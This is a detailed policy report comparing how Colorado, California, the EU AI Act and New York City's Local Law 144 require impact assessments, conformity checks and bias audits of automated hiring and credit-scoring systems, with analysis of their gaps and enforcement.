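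California's scope is narrower than Colorado's. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, its rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. California's separate rules on notices and opt-outs for automated decisions start on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's new act.

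California also defines automated decision-making technology more narrowly, as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. If a recruiter understands the CV score, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result, the software falls outside the definition. The supermarket chain would then need a risk assessment only if something else triggered one, such as processing sensitive information. But if recruiters open only the top twenty CVs, nobody reviews the others, and the chain would probably need an assessment for those rejections.

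### What companies do without a legal duty

Many companies write impact assessments anyway. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) describes how they do it. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works with companies on privacy, consulted more than 60 companies for the research through a workshop, meetings and interviews in 2024, when Colorado's first act was still due to take effect. Some companies were preparing for regulation, while others were worried about their reputation or about staff putting confidential material into someone else's AI tool.

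The companies typically took four steps, though not always in the same order:

1. They started an assessment when something called for one, such as a law, a new product or a new use of an existing system.
2. They gathered information about the model and the system.
3. They weighed the risks and benefits of the particular use.
4. They chose measures to reduce the risks and tested whether these worked.

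Many companies assessed a product more than once. They might do so before letting a team develop it, around launch, and after major changes, since some faults appear only once people are using a system. Some covered several similar uses in one assessment but, like Colorado's act, had no clear test of what counted as similar.

Many had trouble with the second step when they bought a model or system. Suppliers withheld information for commercial reasons, or sent sales staff and lawyers who couldn't answer technical questions. Some suppliers didn't know the answers because they had built their product on a model whose developer had told them little. Even developers can struggle to describe the enormous datasets behind recent generative models. Several companies said that suppliers had begun to share more, and some were producing model or system cards for their own customers.

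One company got better answers from its supplier by citing legal obligations in its industry and the damage that secrecy could do to the supplier's reputation. Colorado's 2024 act would have given every deployer of a high-risk system a similar argument. It required developers to provide, as far as feasible, the model cards and other documents that a deployer needed for its impact assessment, though developers could withhold trade secrets. Without such a duty, a small buyer has little leverage over a large supplier. Berrick also found that companies may examine well-known suppliers less closely. This saves work but is risky, because the supermarket chain can't learn how the software ranks its applicants from the supplier's reputation.

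There is least evidence on whether the safeguards work. Companies often found it hard to tell whether they had reduced a risk to an acceptable level, because some risks are subjective, many have no standard measure, and the conditions of use can change. The chain could easily count the CVs with employment gaps that its recruiters had read, but it would be much harder to establish whether this had given parents and carers a fair chance. Berrick advises companies to compare their methods with those of others and to track results over time. The study relies on companies' own accounts, and many of the companies were members of a privacy organisation, so companies in general may well do less.

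## The EU AI Act: rights assessments and conformity checks for high-risk systems

Unlike Colorado, the European Union has kept its impact assessments for private companies, though it has postponed them. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it, and some deployers must write a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it. Both duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and moved the start to December 2, 2027 for most systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's duties for general-purpose models are separate and already apply.

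Credit scoring is one of the few private-sector uses for which both checks are compulsory. If a software company sells a bank a system that scores personal loan applicants, the software company does the conformity assessment and the bank does the rights assessment. A bank that builds its own system must do both.

### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways a system can become high-risk. The first is that the AI is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to check that product. The second is that the system is intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

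The Omnibus narrowed the first route by tightening the definition of a safety component. A component now counts only if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, software that optimises a factory's energy use may not count, but software that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown is more likely to.

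The bank's system is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those for detecting financial fraud (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). This entry does not cover systems that score only companies.

A provider can classify a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the reasons. The software company can't use this exemption because its system profiles people, and listed systems that do so are always high-risk. For other listed systems, the provider itself makes the first and perhaps most important judgement, as departments do in Canada.

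The Commission published guidance on these questions in May 2026, in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) predicted a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The bank's rights assessment

Article 27 of the Act, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* reproduces, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from three groups of deployers:

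- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services, for example in education, health care, social services or housing;
- anyone who uses AI to score people's credit, or to assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance.

The duty covers only systems on the Annex III list, except those used in critical infrastructure. It doesn't apply to the supermarket chain from the earlier sections, even though the chain's CV-ranking software is high-risk, because the chain is a private company that doesn't provide a public service. A city council that used the same software to hire staff would have to write an assessment. Applicants face much the same risks in both cases, so the distinction is hard to justify from their point of view. Colorado's 2024 act would have covered both employers.

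The assessment has six required parts. The bank might fill them in like this:

1. **How it will use the system.** It will score every online application for a personal loan and refuse applicants below a cut-off.
2. **For how long and how often.** It plans to use the system for three years, on about 200 applications a day.
3. **Who is likely to be affected.** This means all applicants, but especially young adults and recent immigrants, who have short credit histories.
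4. **The specific risks of harm to them.** The system may refuse people who would have repaid, because it has little data about them.
5. **How people will oversee it.** A loan officer with the authority to overturn the result will review refusals close to the cut-off.
6. **What the bank will do if the harm occurs.** Applicants can complain, and a named manager can suspend the system.

When the bank describes the risks of harm, it must consider the information the provider supplied with the system, so it may miss a risk the provider left out.

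The bank must finish the assessment before it first uses the system, and update it when any part is no longer correct. In "similar cases" the bank can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Article 27 doesn't define "similar", and Colorado's act had the same problem with "comparable" systems.

The bank then sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor. Article 27 does not require the bank to wait for approval, consult borrowers or publish the assessment. No answer on the form triggers extra safeguards, whereas a high score does in Canada. The bank could identify a serious risk, describe a weak remedy and go ahead, although other laws, such as anti-discrimination law, might still stop it. The Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for many breaches but not for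 breaches of Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the assessment will depend mainly on national law.

The Spanish consumer group CECU criticises the duty's limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards" in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). It says affected people should take part in the assessments, which should be more transparent so that others can oversee them. Lasek-Markey and Hogan argue in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025) that AI can affect more than the 23 rights the Act identifies, so a bank that works down that list could overlook some of the harm.

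### The GDPR assessment and the draft template

The bank will almost certainly also need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, because it processes personal data to make automated decisions about people. The Act originally said the rights assessment should "complement" the data protection assessment where the two overlapped. The Omnibus made this more practical by letting deployers cite or copy sections of the data protection assessment.

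The bank could probably reuse its description of the data and the people affected, but it would still have to write about matters the GDPR assessment might not cover, such as how loan officers oversee the scores. DLA Piper stresses that the Omnibus does not merge the two assessments, because they have different legal purposes and scopes.

Deployers will have to use an official template, which is unfinished. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, drafted it with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced the draft on November 16, 2026, and the public can comment until January 15, 2027. The draft follows the six parts of Article 27 and comes with an explanatory notice. The Commission also invited deployers to try it on their own systems, which should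 show whether they can answer the questions. The final version will be available as an online form.

ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to consult the public on the template for fundamental rights impact assessments, which the Commission is now doing. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, set out elements for a model template. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* is mainly for public authorities and divides the work into five phases.

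Mantelero also wrote a method for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), which is expressly not official guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the researcher rates likelihood and severity for each right separately on a four-level scale, without converting the ratings to numbers or averaging them. This avoids a weakness of Canada's single score, which can be low even when the effect on one right is severe.

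### The provider's conformity assessment

The software company must show that the credit-scoring system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how it designs, tests and monitors its products.

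The main evidence is the technical file, which describes the system's purpose and design, its training data, the tests the company ran and their results, the known risks, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The file must also cover how accurate the system is for the particular groups it will be used on. It is far more detailed than a model card and is written for regulators, so the public doesn't see it.

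For credit scoring, the company judges this evidence itself, through a procedure known as internal control. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* reproduces the procedure, which has three steps:

1. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical file to decide whether the system meets the requirements too.
3. It checks that the way it designed the system, and the way it will monitor it, match what the file describes.

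The company then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in the EU database.

Suppose the company's tests show that the system wrongly rejects 6% of reliable borrowers overall, but 12% of those under 25. The company has to record the difference and consider what to do about it. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate, so the company decides whether 12% is acceptable. No outsider has to review that decision before the bank starts using the system.

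Article 43 prescribes internal control, without a notified body, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III (Springlex, 2024). A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to do conformity assessments. According to the Act's preamble, limiting outside checks is suitable, at least for an initial phase, because existing certifiers have experience mainly in product safety, which involves different kinds of risk.

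The exception is biometrics, which includes systems that identify people remotely or infer their emotions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* lets the provider choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must use a notified body. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

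AI in regulated products goes through the conformity assessment in the product's own law, which often involves a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. The Omnibus preserves this option, but the manufacturer must also apply standards or specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

| Type of system | Who checks conformity | Which deployers assess rights | Start date |
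|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Provider if it applies harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | Public bodies and private providers of public services | December 2, 2027 |
| Critical infrastructure | Provider | None | December 2, 2027 |
| Credit scoring, life and health insurance | Provider | All | December 2, 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring | Provider | Public bodies and private providers of public services | December 2, 2027 |
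| AI in regulated products | Depends on product law, often a notified body | None | August 2, 2028 |

### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement into a detailed technical procedure. The Commission asks European standards organisations to write the standard, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal if it accepts the result. If a provider then follows the standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Providers may use another method, but they must show that it is good enough, which is usually more expensive and less certain.

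A standard on accuracy could specify how the credit-scoring company should test its system and which groups it should compare. Until one exists, the company has to work this out from the Act's general wording, and a regulator might later disagree with its choices.

The standards are late. The Commission requested them from two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. It announced the first one on October 19, 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), eleven weeks after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. That standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. It can help the software company show that its procedures are sound, but not that its training data are suitable or its scores accurate. DLA Piper lists nine other subjects on which it expects standards, including data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity.

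*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) objects to leaving so much to standards. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard the Commission has requested. Large international companies can afford to send experts to the committees, while civil society groups often have only observer status. The paper quotes Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who had earlier called standardisation "arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur".

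This criticism has more force for AI than for most products. Deciding how much worse a credit score may be for young borrowers is partly a political question, whereas engineers can measure whether a lift cable will hold. The Act tells the people who write standards to seek a balanced representation of interests, though Berendt and colleagues point out that the wording is not binding. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the related problem of secrecy on November 27, 2026, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Opening up the committees could make the standards fairer but also delay them.

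### Notified bodies

An organisation must apply to a national authority to become a notified body. Germany's network regulator explains in *Notification* that the authority checks the organisation's competence and then notifies the Commission and the other member states, hence the name. A notified body can assess only the types of AI it is approved for. The Omnibus added a list of codes for these types, with entries for biometric systems, generative AI and AI agents.

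The number of notified bodies for AI is unclear. The Commission has to keep a public list of them, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 35*, but they have been slow to become available. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were behind in setting up the authorities that approve these bodies for AI in medical devices. The Omnibus partly attributes the heavier burden on companies to the delay in national conformity assessment arrangements.

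To increase the supply of assessment bodies, the Omnibus allows those already approved under product laws, such as the one on medical devices, to assess the AI in those products if they meet certain conditions, including on competence. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by January 28, 2028, about six months before the rules for products begin. Where the product law allows it, a body can apply under both laws at once.

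The shortage matters most for biometric systems. If there are still no harmonised standards for them in December 2027, and the Commission has not written its own specifications, every provider of a new system will need an outside check, so demand for notified bodies would be highest while their assessment criteria were least detailed.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the changes in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025). According to Leaseurope, it wanted the high-risk rules to start some time after the standards became available, and no later than December 2, 2027 for the listed uses. Parliament and the member states instead chose fixed dates, which delayed the rules by sixteen months for the listed uses and twelve months for regulated products. Companies now know when the rules will begin, but the rules can't start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

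The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that enforcing the rules without them would have raised costs too much to justify the original date. This argument is reasonable for conformity assessment. In August 2026 the credit-scoring company would have had to assess its own system without any harmonised standards, and in many countries it might have had no national authority to ask for help.

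The argument is weaker for the rights assessment. The bank needs a template, rather than a technical standard, to describe who applies for its loans and how it could harm them. The AI Office could have drafted that template before November 2026. Borrowers will wait sixteen months longer for both checks, although only the conformity check depended on the standards.

Many borrowers may wait much longer because of the grace period for older systems. If a provider sells a system before the rules begin, the rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. According to the preamble, one sale exempts every later copy of the same type and model. The software company could therefore sell its system to one bank in November 2027 and to twenty others in 2028 without a conformity assessment. The exemption covers deployers too, so the banks would not have to assess the effects on rights.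 Retraining the system on newer loan data might count as a significant change, which would end the exemption. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, but private banks have no such deadline.

The Act had a grace period before the Omnibus, but the postponement gives companies more time to use it. In November 2026, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

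Several other changes in the final text, on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, affect the two checks:

- **Suppliers.** A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the provider. This could help with the problem Berrick found, of suppliers who would not or could not answer questions. Free open-source tools and components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not.
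- **Smaller companies.** They can use a simplified form for the technical file, and notified bodies have to accept it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this now extends to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and meet a financial limit, such as annual turnover of no more than €150 million.
- **Sensitive data.** Deployers, and no longer only providers, may use data such as ethnicity to look for bias in a high-risk system if no other data would do. The bank could use this to check its refusals, but the new provision doesn't oblige it to.
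- **Product law.** Machinery with AI will follow the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements. For other products, the Commission can limit duties under the AI Act that product law already covers equally well.
- **Supervision.** The AI Office will supervise many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms, which already undergo yearly audits under another law. Systems that banks provide mostly stay with national financial supervisors.

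### Whether self-assessment is enough

Berendt and colleagues argue that self-assessment contradicts basic principles of independent oversight, particularly in areas such as education, employment, migration and policing. They want mandatory third-party audits, repeated during a system's life, with affected communities taking part. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a German testing company that might expect to sell such audits, though most of the others are academics.

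They are right that the company deciding whether a 12% error rate for young borrowers is acceptable also wants to sell the system. A dishonest provider could write a misleading file, and an honest one could just as easily miss a problem that an outsider would see. The bank's rights assessment can't make up for this, because the bank depends on the provider for much of its information.

The Act allows checks after sale. The market surveillance authority can demand the technical file and fine the provider. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through that authority when they need it for their work. These powers give the provider a reason to do the assessment properly. But someone has to suspect a problem first, and a rejected borrower cannot see how the system treats other people.

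The arguments for self-assessment are about cost and capacity. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. The estimate seems to cover compliance in general, so it doesn't show how much an outside check would add. Either sum would matter to a small software company, but a bank that lends millions of euros through such a system could easily afford it.

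The limited capacity of notified bodies is the better argument. Member states have been slow to approve them even for medical devices, where certifiers have years of experience. If every new hiring, education and credit system needed a certificate from a notified body in December 2027, there would probably be a long queue. Some bodies might approve systems carelessly to clear it, and a certificate issued that way could be worse than none, since a bank using the system would trust it.

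An outside check by a notified body would also have limits. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, so some would not call it a third party. It would assess the system and the provider's procedures, but not the cut-off the bank later chooses or whether its loan officers ever overturn a refusal. Someone independent would have to review the bank's rights assessment to examine those, and the Act doesn't require that review either.

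The shortage of notified bodies justifies self-assessment for now, but not permanently. The Act lets the Commission move any of the other listed uses to outside assessment without a new law, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether enough notified bodies exist. Credit scoring would be a sensible early candidate, because banks can pay for the check and later repayments show how often scores were wrong, at least for applicants who got a loan.

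## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City has required outside audits of hiring tools such as CV-ranking software since July 2023, when Local Law 144 took effect. Under the EU AI Act, the company that sells such software will assess it instead. Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). An employer must have its hiring tool audited every year and publish a summary of the results, but the law does not require it to stop using the tool, however bad the results are. Few employers have published an audit, and the published audits reveal little about whether a particular employer's tool discriminates.

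### What the law requires

New York City's law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and gives the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). According to Workforce Bulletin's *New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Publishes FAQs* (2023), the job must be based in a New York City office at least part of the time, but a remote job also counts if the worker reports mainly to such an office.

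The tool must use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The employer must also use that output in one of three ways:

- it relies on the output alone;
- it gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- it lets the output overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The law probably covers the supermarket chain's software if recruiters open only the top twenty CVs, because the ranking alone then eliminates everyone else. It doesn't cover the software if they read every CV and give the score no more weight than work experience. The law puts no duties on the software company because, as Wright and colleagues explain, the city can regulate employers in its jurisdiction but not developers based elsewhere.

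The auditor must be able to judge the tool impartially and must not have helped to develop, distribute or use it. During the audit, the auditor cannot work for the vendor or for an employer that uses the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rule's definition of an auditor requires no licence or training. Employers can hire and pay the auditor, who would therefore be a second party as Groves, Winecoff and Bogen define the term.

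Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit in the jobs section of its website, but it does not have to publish the full audit. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep both the summary and this date online for six months after it last uses the tool.

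Applicants who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice, which can be a line in the job advert. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The penalty is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day. According to Wright and colleagues, the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting.

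### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

If a tool decides who advances, the auditor calculates the share of each group's applicants who advance, called the selection rate. If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, called the scoring rate. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability.

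Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 42 of the women advance. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84.

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls this "merely a rule of thumb", and a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle a court case. Local Law 144 sets no threshold for the ratio.

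In one of the city's own examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and the women's impact ratio is 0.82. But only 3 of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. With so few people, the gap could partly be chance, but it is large enough to investigate. The employer complies with Local Law 144 once it publishes the table of results and gives the required notices. The law contains no guidance on fixing the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

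The scoring rate has a more basic flaw, because it uses the median score as its cutoff and employers rarely do. Suppose the chain's software ranks 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the top twenty CVs belong to 16 men and 4 women, and recruiters open only those, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate. The audit's figure would be accurate, but the audit would miss the gap that affects candidates' chances. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

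A single ratio can also hide differences between jobs. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines Barcelona's public employment agency, where women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the impact ratio for shortlisting in mid-salary jobs was 0.786, and there were salary gaps within 15 of 20 sectors. The paper argues that an audit under Local Law 144 would have found the system non-discriminatory. That is a little unfair to the law, which doesn't require audits to decide whether a system discriminates and measures who gets past the tool rather than who is hired. Still, the law lets an auditor combine different jobs in one calculation, which could hide the same gap.

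### Employers decide whether the law covers them

To test the law from a job seeker's position, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample overrepresents professional jobs.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
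|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. It would be natural to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study doesn't support this. An employer with no audit on its website might be in any of these positions:

- it doesn't use a hiring tool of this kind;
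- it uses one but has never heard of the law;
- it has decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- it is still looking or waiting for an auditor;
- it has an audit but has chosen not to publish it;
- it sends its notices by email or post;
- it has published the documents where nobody can find them.

Some employers that publish no audit are violating the law and others are acting legally, but an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that publish audits, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

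The employers' replies suggest that many had decided the law didn't apply to them. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers for the study. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not cover them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York City. Another employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

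Two companies can use identical software and have different duties under New York City's law, because its definition of a covered tool depends on how much weight recruiters give the software's score. Colorado's broader 2024 definition would probably have covered both companies. New York's narrower definition lets an employer avoid the law by describing its hiring process in a way that falls outside it, and there is no formal way to challenge that description.

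### Few audits are public, and they are hard to find

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, job adverts, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and compared their list with those of other researchers. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for each combination of tool and job as one audit. Eleven auditing firms produced them, and 31 employers and vendors posted them.

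Researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to manage applications. The gap doesn't show how many companies are breaking the law, since some of that software only stores CVs and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

Some employers also posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers had to drop one report from their data because its owner took it down before they could check their figures. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although a tool still in use needs a new audit every year.

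Published audits may well show better results than unpublished ones. Wright and colleagues found only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Elsewhere they put the share above 0.8 at 96%, which doesn't quite match. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not respond to their inquiry, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

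An employer with a bad audit result has reason to hide it, because someone suing for discrimination could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking Local Law 144 at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and say that a federal case or private lawsuit can cost much more. A lawyer could therefore advise a client that breaking the publication rule is safer than following it. The law would work better if employers had to file their audits with the city before using a tool, as Gerchick and colleagues propose. Employers would still dislike publishing bad results, but the city could check what they publish against a list of filed audits.

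Gerchick and colleagues found more low ratios than the earlier study did, with 53% of audits in their larger sample containing at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure because a full audit can contain more than twenty ratios, and only one has to be low for the audit to be counted. No low ratios came from comparing men with women overall; they all came from comparing races or combinations of race and sex, which is a strong argument for requiring those breakdowns.

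### The data behind the ratios

Applicants often don't state their sex or race, and the audit excludes those applicants from its ratios. In the sample that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 83% of audits lacked this information for at least some applicants. Several lacked it for far more applicants than they included in the ratios.

This can change the result considerably. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advanced, so the women's impact ratio was 0.84. If there were another 20 applicants whose sex was unrecorded, and all were women who did not advance, the women's selection rate would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.70. If all 20 were women who advanced, the rate would be 62 out of 120 and the ratio about 1.03.

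Gerchick and colleagues calculated a range for each impact ratio in the published audits that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown group. For a group with *a* applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants of unknown group, the selection rate must lie between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). They divided both limits by the rate of the group with the highest selection rate, which they held fixed. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8.

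That is a worst case, and the researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. In the example, 10 of the 20 missing people would then be women, and the ratio would be 0.76 if none of those women advanced and the missing men did no worse than the other men. If none of the missing men advanced either, the ratio would return to 0.84. A published ratio of 0.84 is therefore weak evidence against discrimination when many people are missing, but the calculation doesn't show that 70% or even 28% of the results hide discrimination.

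An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on a handful of people can be misleading. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. The auditor must still publish the number of applicants in the group and their selection or scoring rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

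The rule also lets employers pool their data. A vendor can give an auditor the records of many customers, and each customer can publish the combined result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If the supermarket chain supplied 200 of 20,000 applicants, its own results would hardly affect the ratio on its website. A reader usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues think that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for tools made by the vendor HireVue include results from the same analyses. The rule may allow this, but a JetBlue applicant would reasonably expect the audit JetBlue posted to cover the company's own hiring.

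An employer that lacks enough real data can use test data instead. Only 16% of the reports did so, while 75% used data from real applicants and the rest did not make their source clear. Some of the test data was useless. One audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, which could not show whether the hiring tool was biased. Another used data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

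*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Access is a practical problem because the vendor, not the employer, usually holds the training data and runs the model. An auditor can also exclude data from certain periods, as long as the summary discloses the exclusion.

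Some companies present an audit as showing that a hiring tool is free of bias. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool on anything.

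### Enforcement

The city has mostly waited for complaints. But rejected applicants can't easily complain, because they may not know that software ranked them, let alone how much weight a recruiter gave the ranking. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports two complaints in two years.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department's website also gave unclear instructions for making a complaint.

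The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases. These were unproven, and several could involve the same company, but a gap this large is hard to explain by differences in judgement. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped with the statistics.

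Some violations would have been easy to spot without a complaint or statistical training. Employers must publish the date they first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it in 86% of the audits they studied. When they published their paper in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and write down its procedures. It also agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, though the firm conducts these audits and so benefits when employers worry about them.

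Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. His priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions, and WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In a speech in autumn 2026, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

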